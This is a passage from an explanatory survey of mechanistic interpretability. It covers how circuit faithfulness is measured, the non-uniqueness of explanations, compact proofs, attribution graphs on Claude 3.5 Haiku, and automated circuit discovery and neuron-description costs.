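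Full causal scrubbing treats every path from input to output separately. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the method impractical, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can pass through any of the 12 heads or skip them all, and can then pass through the MLP or skip it. That makes 26 options per layer and 26¹² paths, or about 95 quadrillion.

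### The score depends on the ablation

Miller and colleagues mainly studied the simpler faithfulness tests that most researchers use. Anyone running such a test must choose whether to ablate whole heads or single connections, whether to ablate them at every token, and what to replace their activations with. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two matched on all of these choices.

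They then varied these choices for Wang and colleagues' circuit. The score rose substantially when they ablated connections instead of whole heads. It fell when they replaced activations with those from another sentence instead of an average, and when they ablated at every token instead of only at positions outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections at particular tokens, and the test that best matched this description gave a median score well over 100 per cent. A score that high is also a failure of faithfulness, because the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the model does.

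A circuit's score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2 / 2.25, or 89 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average about 138 per cent. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gave the lower score for their circuit too.

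Scores for individual sentences also varied widely. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers were tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences. This is a more serious problem than the missing 13 per cent, because a researcher explaining one particular answer can't assume the average applies to it.

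There is often no single correct ablation, because different ablations test different claims. When a model's task is to predict a name, setting activations to zero removes even the information that a name should come next, so a circuit that passes this test has to include the components that supply it. A circuit tested with average activations doesn't need those components, because the averages preserve that information. Miller and colleagues showed the same effect in tiny transformers compiled from known programs, where one connection carried only information about token positions. The connection belonged in the circuit if they ablated with zeros, but not if they used activations from other inputs, which contain the same positions.

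Researchers can make scores comparable by agreeing on a procedure, such as the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*, 2025). Its results support attribution methods, which estimate how much each component contributes without ablating them all one by one. They also cast doubt on whether sparse autoencoders help locate variables that researchers already know a model uses. A benchmark can show which method does best under its rules, but researchers still have to decide whether those rules match the claim they want to make.

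### Several explanations can pass the same tests

Even a perfect score would not show that a circuit is the only explanation of a behaviour. In "Everything, Everywhere, All at Once", Méloux and colleagues trained networks so small that they could list every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, giving 45,543 explanations in total.

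They also started from algorithms and looked for them in the network. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and return 1 if either holds. These algorithms give the same answers through different intermediate steps. The researchers tested each with a form of activation patching, which requires that changing a step in the algorithm always has the same effect on the output as changing the matching neurons in the network. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and together they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

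Some of this ambiguity arises because the combinations of values that would distinguish two explanations never occur on ordinary inputs. For example, if two neurons are never active together, a third neuron that responds to either could be computing OR or XOR, which differ only when both are active.

As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. When they trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number fell, at least up to four gates. Language models learn an enormous number of tasks, so their components may be more constrained than those of a network that only computes XOR. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers couldn't list all the circuits, but they found 3,209 valid ones in the last few layers alone.

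Choosing the simplest circuit that reproduces a behaviour doesn't always show how the system works. In "The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability", Méloux and colleagues describe a system with an input of 0 or 1 and two parts, A and B, that each copy it. The output is 1 if either part is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the system's output perfectly, and so does a circuit with only B. Both are as simple as possible, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer one, and both are wrong about how the system works because each leaves out a part that the system uses.

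Further interventions resolve this case. If a researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the system outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, so only the circuit with both parts remains. Extra interventions of this kind can reduce the number of acceptable explanations but never increase it. In a large network, it is hard to know which interventions to try, because one pathway may back up another only in certain contexts.

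Non-uniqueness matters most to someone who wants to remove a behaviour. A researcher who believed the explanation that includes only A would delete A and find that the behaviour had not changed.

### Random networks as a control

Researchers also need to know whether their method would have found an explanation where none exists. Méloux and colleagues recommend running the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights. If B random networks are tested and b of them score at least as well as the real one, the probability of such a result by chance is about

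p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, so the control need not take much compute.

The researchers tried this on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an early language model, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance. But none did significantly better than probes on the same layer of 100 random networks. The words of a review reveal a lot about its sentiment, and some of that information survives random processing.

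Other findings passed the test. Probes for parts of speech did better on the middle layers of BERT than on the random networks. Probes on the small language model Pythia-160m could predict the locations of places from their names, and by the final layers they clearly outperformed probes on networks with randomised layers. But the original token vectors already contained much of the geographical information, so a comparison with guessing would have greatly exaggerated what the layers add.

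A network with entirely random weights is not a suitable control for a circuit that identifies indirect objects, because the network can't do the task and so has no behaviour for a circuit to reproduce. Méloux and colleagues suggest alternatives, such as randomising one block or using a partly trained version of the model. They regard all such controls as a minimal test. A control can rule out an explanation that the method would have produced anyway, but it can't show which of two explanations is better when both beat the random networks.

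### Measuring understanding with proofs

The tests so far measure how well a circuit does on a sample of inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead asked whether an explanation could help prove that a model performs well across all inputs. They judged an explanation by how short a proof it allowed and how high a level of performance the proof guaranteed.

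For a small model, running it on every input always gives a proof of this kind, but the proof is very long and requires no understanding of the model. A proof that accuracy is at least zero is very short but useless. Understanding the model should allow a short proof that still gives a strong guarantee.

The researchers trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The models were right 99.92 per cent of the time on average. The head attends more to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each step up, and copies what it attends to.

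| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check the model's separate paths on simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Use the full explanation, but treat small variations crudely | 2 million | 34.9% |

The 95.3 per cent proof relies on knowing how the model's parts fit together. Gross and colleagues showed that if the model is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the more varied sequences built from them, so they could skip checking most inputs. The shorter proofs also use the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of a number.

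To guarantee a result, a proof must assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. Ordinary ablation replaces the unexplained parts with typical values, but here the researchers used the most damaging values. A little extra knowledge can improve the guarantee a lot, as the last two rows of the table show. Some quantities vary a lot with one number in the sequence and hardly at all with another. By assuming the worst only about the small variation, the researchers doubled the guarantee without making the proof noticeably longer.

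More faithful explanations also gave better guarantees for proofs of the same length. The researchers approximated each model's attention by a single pattern based on the size of the numbers, and the guarantee tended to be stronger in models where this pattern dominated more. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation for accuracy and simplicity.

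The main obstacle is noise. The attention pattern comes from multiplying several matrices, each of which is roughly a simple pattern plus small errors with no apparent structure. These errors mostly cancel in the real model, but proving that they do requires either multiplying out the matrices, which takes many more operations, or giving a reason why the errors must cancel.

Errors in the same direction add up much faster than independent ones, and a proof has to allow for this at every multiplication. When Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed essentially nothing.

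A weak guarantee therefore suggests that researchers' understanding is incomplete, not that the model is bad. The transformers were right 99.92 per cent of the time, but the full explanation guaranteed only 70 per cent accuracy. To guarantee more, researchers would have to explain why the noise stays harmless, and Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases no short explanation exists.

### Tiny models as a test of full understanding

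One response is to replace proofs with well-founded estimates. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, treats an explanation as a way to estimate a model's performance by reasoning from its weights. Researchers can try this on ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. When ARC published *AlgZoo*, the largest model it thought it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. It had put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters and failed.

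ARC judges an estimate of a model's accuracy in two ways. The practical test requires the estimate to come as close to the true accuracy as running the model on random inputs would, for the same amount of computation. A stricter test, which ARC calls surprise accounting, counts the coincidences that remain. Whenever an explanation relies on checking a fact about the weights, ARC adds the number of bits needed to specify that fact to the total. ARC considers a model fully understood if the total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the model.

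The simplest model in the post has 10 parameters and picks the position of the second-largest of two numbers, which is the smaller one. ARC divided the possible inputs into six regions in which the model follows a simple linear rule. In four of them, the rule always gives the right answer. In the other two, whether it is right depends on two coefficients that are equal to within about one part in 2,000, and this mismatch causes an error about once in 13,000 inputs. The explanation needed 14 bits for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for the first four regions and 22 for the near-equal coefficients. ARC thought the total of 40 bits plausibly matched the amount of optimisation in training.

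The 432-parameter model does the same task for ten numbers, with 16 hidden neurons and 95.3 per cent accuracy. ARC worked out roughly what five of the neurons do. One stores the largest number so far, not counting the latest, and another stores how far the latest number exceeds that maximum. Others compare the latest number with the largest of various subsets. Using this idea, ARC hand-built a similar model with 22 hidden neurons that is right 99 per cent of the time.

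The researchers still couldn't estimate the trained model's accuracy well. Most of the other 11 neurons have many more connections, and the researchers couldn't match them to neurons in the handmade model. Their approximations also had larger errors for more complicated neurons. They had found a good way to do the task and evidence that the trained model partly uses it, but they couldn't explain why the trained model is right 95.3 per cent of the time.

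By this standard, even the circuit for indirect objects is far from a full explanation, since Wang and colleagues measured GPT-2 small's accuracy by running the model, which is usually the sensible method. Running the 432-parameter model on 10,000 random sequences would give its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points, and ARC said that matching this efficiency by reasoning from the weights would be a major breakthrough. But 10,000 samples would almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in a billion inputs, and estimating such low probabilities is one of the main uses ARC intends for its methods.

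## Do circuit findings carry over to larger models and other tasks?

The circuit for indirect objects explains one kind of sentence in one small model, so its value depends partly on how much of it researchers can use elsewhere. Circuit research can scale to larger models, to more inputs, or to more behaviours per hour of human work, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. Researchers have found the same kinds of attention head in models of very different sizes, and much of one circuit reappeared in a second task. But when researchers at Anthropic traced how a model answers individual prompts, they got satisfying results on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even short ones took hours of work.

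### Induction heads in models of many sizes

Induction heads are the clearest case of a finding that carried over to larger models. Elhage and colleagues had explained them in very small transformers without MLPs. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then studied 34 transformers, using a definition that doesn't require reading a model's weights. They gave each model a repeated sequence of random tokens and counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the token that had followed the current one earlier in the sequence and raised that token's score.

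Induction heads formed early in training in models of every size with more than one layer. At the same point, the models suddenly improved at in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text. The researchers measured in-context learning as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th. A difference of −0.4 nats, for example, would mean that a model typically gave the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. A change to the architecture that shifted when induction heads could form also shifted when the improvement occurred.

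Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might do most of the in-context learning in large models too, perhaps by matching similar sequences as well as identical ones. Their evidence gets weaker as models get larger. They could ablate the heads and explain the mechanism in small models without MLPs, but for large models they relied mainly on correlations, which could be caused by something else that develops at the same time as the heads.

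*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) adds causal evidence from models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. With all their induction heads ablated, the two smaller models predicted artificial token sequences no better than chance. The largest still beat chance but did much worse than before. Ablating the same number of other heads made little difference. Induction heads therefore matter in models of this size, but tests on artificial sequences provide little evidence of how much the heads contribute to predicting ordinary text.

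### A multiple-choice circuit in a 70-billion-parameter model

Finding a new circuit in a large model is harder than looking for a known kind of head. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for a new circuit in Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with about 600 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. They studied how it answers multiple-choice questions, which requires working out the right answer and then outputting the matching letter, and examined only the second step. They could not have used a much smaller model, because a version with 7 billion parameters chose the right letter only 26 per cent of the time, about as often as guessing, compared with 68 per cent for the full model.

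Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP layers. The researchers calculated how much each one directly raised the score of the correct letter, and found that 32 heads and 13 MLP layers accounted for 80 per cent of the total positive effect. When they copied the activations of these 45 components from one question into the model's run on another, the model mostly gave the first question's answer. Their methods therefore worked on a much larger model, at least for the last part of the circuit and for six subjects that Chinchilla knew well.

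Working out what the heads represent was harder. The researchers focused on "correct letter" heads, which attend to the letter of the right answer and copy it to the output. They could compress the information each head used to choose among the letters into three dimensions without harming its performance. They guessed that these dimensions encode an answer's position in the list, such as "second item".

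Position explains part of what the heads do, but they also seem to depend on the particular letters used as labels. Changing the punctuation between answers made little difference, but when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, the simplified heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With numbers, the heads seemed to contribute nothing, although Chinchilla itself did badly on those questions.

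In a post also called *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Nanda wrote that nothing fundamental had broken at this scale, but described the work as "a many month manual slog". He guessed that such heads are messy in models of all sizes. If so, researchers could learn about the same problems faster in small models.

### Are circuits in larger models harder to explain?

Even when a small model and a large one perform a task equally well, the large one may use more components. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For each of four simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's performance. Larger models tended to have larger circuits, even though most of the models ended up about equally good at the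 tasks. The correlation between model size and circuit size ranged from 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task.

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) argues that the design of a model's attention matters more than its size. He or she compares Pythia with Qwen2.5, which uses grouped-query attention, where groups of heads share the weights that determine what they can find at each token and what they copy from it. Venkatesh ablated heads, starting with the most important, and counted how many it took to cause 80 per cent damage to a model's performance.

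| Model | Indirect objects | Repeated sequences | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

These counts show how easily a behaviour breaks, which may have little to do with how easy it is to explain. In both Qwen models, the critical head for indirect objects and for factual recall is in the first layer. Many unrelated tasks could depend on a head that early, much as different games depended on the same transistors in Jonas and Kording's microprocessor. The comparison is also uneven. The 28 heads in each layer of Qwen2.5-7B share four sets of weights, so disabling one set affects seven heads. Venkatesh also acknowledges that the two families differ in training data and methods as well as attention. To isolate the effect of attention, researchers would need to train matched models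 with and without shared weights.

### The algorithm can outlast the heads

Developers often keep training a model after researchers have studied it. Tigges and colleagues therefore followed Pythia's circuits through 300 billion tokens of training. In Pythia-160M, one head started copying names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion, and other heads took its place. Near the end of training, another head replaced the model's main head for continuing sequences, such as "Thursday" to "Friday".

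Once the circuit for indirect objects had formed, however, its steps hardly changed. The researchers used path patching to compare the effect of the heads responsible for each step with the effect of all the heads that could have influenced that step. The resulting scores stayed fairly steady and were generally above 50 per cent. The heads that directly affected the output scored above 70 per cent.

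A description of the algorithm therefore stayed accurate for longer than a list of heads. Anyone monitoring a particular name mover would have to check after further training that it still copied names. The algorithm was also similar in larger Pythia models, although the smallest Pythia model that could do the task did not use duplicate-token heads. The similarity is encouraging, but all these models were trained on the same data, and the tasks were simple. The researchers warn that harder tasks could allow more varied algorithms.

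### One circuit, two tasks

If a model used a different circuit for every task, explaining the circuits one by one would be impractical. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether the circuit for identifying indirect objects also helps with a task that looks unrelated. In that task, the prompt lists three objects of different colours, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them.

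GPT-2 small does badly on this task, so the researchers first had to find the indirect-object circuit again in GPT-2 Medium. All of Wang and colleagues' groups of heads were there, but the negative name movers behaved differently. In GPT-2 small, these heads can lower the score of the correct name. The head with this label in GPT-2 Medium attends only to the repeated name, so it helps the model, and it had the largest effect of any head.

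The two tasks shared 25 (78 per cent) of the 32 heads most important for either one. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about two heads. In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word and others copy the answer. The repeated word is the name to ignore in the indirect-object task and the object to look up in the colour task, where three "content gatherer" heads pass on which object it is. When the researchers stopped these three heads from reading the question, accuracy fell to 35 per cent, close to a random choice among three colours.

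GPT-2 Medium's accuracy on the second task, which involves colours, was initially only 49.6 per cent. The heads that suppress the wrong name in the first task were also active in the second, but they spread their signal over all the colours instead of picking out the wrong ones. The researchers adjusted four heads to make this part of the circuit work as it does for names, and accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent. This is stronger evidence of reuse than the overlap alone, because the researchers used their explanation of one task to predict how to change the model's behaviour on another.

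Reuse has limits. In GPT-2 small, a known circuit for choosing a later year has essentially no heads in common with the one for indirect objects. Even rewording a prompt can change a circuit. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cites Nainani and colleagues' finding that the indirect-object circuit gained extra connections from the input on altered prompts. The paper also reports that heads chosen using symbolic problems affected the answers to the same kind of problem in ordinary language. But both versions required a yes-or-no answer, so the shared heads might only help to produce that answer.

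### How an attribution graph is made

The studies described so far explain a task by averaging over many similar prompts. An attribution graph instead traces how a model chose one token on one prompt, and researchers can build a graph without first designing a task. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the version that most later work builds on.

The researchers began by building a replacement model, in which a cross-layer transcoder replaces the original model's MLPs. When they did this for an 18-layer research model, using a transcoder with 10 million features, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on about half of a set of prompts. They had chosen prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80 per cent confident, which excluded the easiest cases.

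For each prompt, they then corrected the replacement by adding error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder's output is missing. They also froze the attention patterns and rescaling factors at the values from the original run. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. With these values fixed, each feature's input is a simple sum:

hₜ = Σₛ aₛwₛₜ

Here hₜ is the input to feature t before its activation threshold, aₛ is the strength of an earlier node s, and wₛₜ is the strength of the connection between them. Each product aₛwₛₜ becomes an arrow in the graph. The error nodes have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, because nobody knows what produced them.

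A short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers keep only the parts with the most influence on the output. They make all the connection strengths positive, scale them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1, and put them in a table A. The total influence along paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + …

A path's strength is the product of the strengths of its links. If a "Dallas" node supplied half the input to a "Texas" node, which supplied 40 per cent of the input to "Austin", that path would have a strength of 0.2. Pruning a graph usually removes about 90 per cent of its nodes and 20 per cent of the behaviour it explains. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features that remain in the graph. For one prompt, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87, and the default version with 55 nodes scored 0.70.

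Next, a person groups the remaining features into "supernodes", each made up of features that play the same role on the prompt. When the model had to complete an acronym, for example, three features responded to "digital" in different contexts. The researchers grouped them because only the word's first letter mattered for this task. They tried to automate this step, but none of the methods they tried produced all the groupings they needed.

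The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, because the replacement model could reach the same output in a different way. The researchers tested it by suppressing or strengthening groups of features in the original model and checking whether other features and the output changed as the graph predicted. Across pairs of features, the predicted influence correlated with the measured effect at 0.72. The predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change but became much worse over many layers. The tests kept attention fixed and usually used whichever range of layers gave the largest effect, so they tend to favour the graph.

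### Tracing an answer from Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". It could have memorised the answer, or it could have identified the state first.

In the graph, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also had a shortcut from Dallas to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in Claude itself, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model gave an answer that was not a capital.

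They then found the features that represented California in a similar prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features in the original prompt and activated the California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used an intermediate representation of the state, because the researchers changed only that step and got the capital they expected. The experiment doesn't show how much the shortcut normally contributes, or that the model takes the same two steps for every such question.

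### A quarter of prompts, at a few hours each

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, without fixed criteria. They also say their published examples are successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The figure therefore doesn't mean they understand a quarter of Claude, or that the method would work on a quarter of ordinary conversations.

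Frozen attention explains many of the failures. In a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", an induction head could supply "Sally". The graph shows only that the model output "Sally" because the name appeared earlier. It doesn't show how the model locates the name, which researchers had already explained in 2021. Similarly, for multiple-choice questions, the graph traces the output "B" back to the letter in the question but doesn't show how the model selected that letter, the step that Lieberum and colleagues had studied.

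Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that understanding a circuit takes a few hours of work, even for prompts of only tens of words. If each attempt took three hours and one in four succeeded, a satisfying explanation would take about 12 hours. Each graph also explains only one output token, so tracing every token in a 500-token answer at three hours each would take 1,500 hours, or about nine months of full-time work. In practice, researchers would trace only the tokens they cared about, but they might not know in advance which ones.

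### What later versions improved

In July 2025, Anthropic published a way to explain attention patterns through interactions between features and add the results to attribution graphs. This addresses the largest gap in the original method, although pairs of features complicate the graphs. Anthropic had already released open-source tools for tracing circuits in open models. Neuronpedia hosts replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI.

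Work in 2026 has mostly made tracing easier and applied it to more kinds of model. *ADAG* (2026) describes a system that traces MLP neurons directly, so researchers don't have to train a transcoder first. The system then groups the neurons and describes each group automatically. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave a language model descriptions of the features and had it group them into supernodes. On questions like the one about Dallas, it formed a supernode for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts. This is much easier than gaining satisfying insight into an arbitrary prompt, because the researchers already knew which step to look for.

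Researchers have also traced a version of Gemma 3 that takes both images and text. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that computing the graph for a simple question about an image took 20 minutes on a single high-end graphics processor. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends the method to diffusion models, which create an image by removing noise in many steps. Each of its graphs explains one feature at one position and one step, so fully explaining an image would require a huge number of graphs.

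### What researchers could reuse

The most reusable findings are about kinds of component and how they work together. Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by a simple test, so other researchers could look for them in a new model without repeating the original analysis. Lieberum and colleagues described content gatherers in Chinchilla, a large model, and Merullo and colleagues then recognised similar heads in the smaller GPT-2 Medium. In each case, researchers knew from earlier work what to look for, but they still had to find the particular heads and test them.

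Some attribution graphs also led to more general explanations. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the size of the sum, while another uses features that respond to numbers ending in 6 and 9 to work out its last digit. The researchers then studied the features active across all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Most of the connections between them made sense and formed a more general version of the same circuit.

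Addition is unusually well suited to interpreting connections across prompts, because the researchers could list every problem and see exactly when each feature was active. Outside addition, they found most connections hard to interpret this way, partly because many features have strong connections but are never active together. Labels could not always be reused across prompts either. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, so a supernode for saying "during" has to contain different features on different prompts.

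## How much of the analysis can be automated?

Attribution graphs can take researchers hours of work per prompt, far too long for models that answer millions of prompts. Programs and AI models can already do part of this work, including picking out the connections that matter to a simple behaviour, describing a neuron for about five US cents, and suggesting what each part of a known circuit does. In tests from 2026, AI agents often found the right explanation but were less reliable at testing it, and people have time to check only a small share of the results.

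### Searching for circuits

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) divides circuit research into three steps. Researchers first choose a behaviour, prompts that produce it and a way to measure it. They then decide which parts of the model to treat as units. Finally, they patch activations repeatedly to remove every connection that doesn't matter to the behaviour. The paper's algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), automates only the third step.

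One of their tests used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC treats the model as a graph in which edges connect attention heads and MLP layers. It starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. For each edge into a component, it replaces the activation passing along that edge with the activation from a prompt that gives no reason to prefer a later year. It then measures how far the predictions have moved from the full model's, using KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they are identical. If G is the full model, H is the graph so far and H′ is that graph without the edge, ACDC deletes the edge permanently when

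D(G‖H′) − D(G‖H) < τ

where τ is a threshold that the researcher sets. When it has tried every edge into one component, it moves on to the next, until it reaches the input.

On this task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and the edges covered all five component types in the published circuit. ACDC doesn't determine what any of these components do.

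The results depend heavily on the settings. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, ACDC did badly when it replaced activations with ones from other prompts but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. It also tends to miss components that make the right answer less likely, such as the negative name movers in the indirect-object circuit. If the goal is to preserve the logit difference, deleting one of these heads improves the score, so ACDC removes it. With KL divergence, it kept them only at very low thresholds. Conmy and colleagues add that the hand-made circuits probably include unnecessary edges and lack some important ones, so a mismatch isn't always ACDC's mistake.

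### Attribution patching

ACDC has to run the model again for every edge it tests. Attribution patching estimates the effect of every edge from just two forward runs and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find how the output would respond to a tiny change in each activation. If e is the activation on an edge in the original run, e′ is its value on the other prompt and L is the measure of behaviour, then

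estimated effect = (e′ − e) · ∂L/∂e

The method assumes that an effect is proportional to the change in activation. If raising an activation by 0.1 raises the score by 0.05, it predicts that raising the activation by 2 will raise the score by 1, even if the real effect levels off long before that.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) ranked edges by this estimate, kept the highest-ranked ones, and compared the results with three circuits found by hand. Attribution patching separated the circuit's edges from the rest better than ACDC on two tasks and worse on one. However, in a small model that completes Python documentation, the estimates matched the true effects of patching only weakly (R² = 0.27) and were typically about double their size. The ranking can still be useful because it only has to put the important edges near the top.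 Running ACDC on the edges that attribution patching kept gave better results than attribution patching alone.

Underestimating a component's importance does more harm than overestimating it, because researchers may never look at the component again. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two common causes of these false negatives and corrected for them. They also found a way to bound the probability that others remain, which helps researchers support a claim that a component is irrelevant.

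Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the way the rest of the network responds to a change. Their correction adds a term for curvature:

effect ≈ g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the change in the activation, g is the gradient and H describes how the gradient changes. Attribution patching had ranked one head in GPT-2's indirect-object circuit 27th, although its true effect ranked 7th. The correction moved it up to 12th.

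The correction works much better for some tasks than others. Zhang and Wang measured the error on the five most important components as a share of the range of true effects. In Llama-3.1-8B, applying the correction in five small steps reduced this error from 19.8 to 3.5 per cent for indirect objects, but only from 53.2 to 48.7 per cent for factual recall. They also devised a warning score for unreliable estimates. In Pythia-410M, it caught 89 per cent of the large errors, but it flagged 40 per cent of components, and most of those were false alarms. Researchers can therefore use a fast search to decide where to look first, but it is weak evidence that the components it rejects don't matter.

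### Describing components

Once a program has found the important components, someone has to work out what they do. For single neurons, researchers still use the loop that Bills and colleagues introduced, in which an explainer model describes the neuron and a simulator model predicts its activations from the description. The score is usually the correlation between the predicted activations, s, and the actual ones, a:

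r = Σ(s − s̄)(a − ā) / √[Σ(s − s̄)² × Σ(a − ā)²]

where s̄ and ā are averages. A perfect score is 1, and predictions unrelated to the activations score about 0. The score ignores scale. If the actual activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 2 and the simulator predicts 0, 0, 4 and 1, it gets a perfect score although its positive predictions are all half what they should be.

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research group Transluce used this loop in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* to describe every MLP neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with separate descriptions for positive and negative activations. For each description, a small AI model wrote 25 candidates, and the researchers kept the one with the highest score. Choosing among many candidates helps because their scores can differ widely. Among five example candidates for one neuron, a description about technical information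 scored 0.01, while one listing word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86.

On 100 random neurons, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average. A human expert, who could revise each description after seeing its score, averaged 0.55 and needed about 3.6 minutes per description. At that speed, describing both signs of all 458,752 neurons would take one person about 55,000 hours, or more than 27 years of full-time work.

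Even a high-scoring description can leave out what a neuron does. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a summary of the original work, gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It could be causing the model to capitalise the next word, or it could be counting sentences. The description would be the same in both cases, because the loop uses only the text that activates the neuron.

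Researchers can find such gaps by intervening on the neuron. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested the GPT-4 descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons this way and found that even the most confident descriptions had high error rates and that the neurons had little of the causal effect the descriptions implied. Descriptions from Tigges and colleagues (2026) did much better in a causal test, which suggests that better explainers and direct experiments on each neuron can fix part of the problem.

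### The cost of describing a whole model

Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, 14,336 in each of its 32 layers. Choi and colleagues spent $15,951 on writing descriptions of them and $5,174 on scoring the descriptions, or about 4.6 cents per neuron. Features can be cheaper to describe. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that describing 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost between $1,300 and $8,500, depending on which model wrote the descriptions, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. The cost grows in proportion to the number of components, so describing and scoring 100 times as many neurons would cost about $2 million at Choi and colleagues' price, which a large AI company could easily afford.

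Connections are a different matter. The number of pairs of neurons is

n(n − 1)/2 = 458,752 × 458,751 / 2 ≈ 105 billion

Describing every pair of neurons at 4.6 cents per pair would cost about $4.8 billion, and even at EleutherAI's lowest price per feature it would cost about $90 million. Doubling the number of neurons would roughly quadruple these costs. There are also about 16 quadrillion groups of three neurons.

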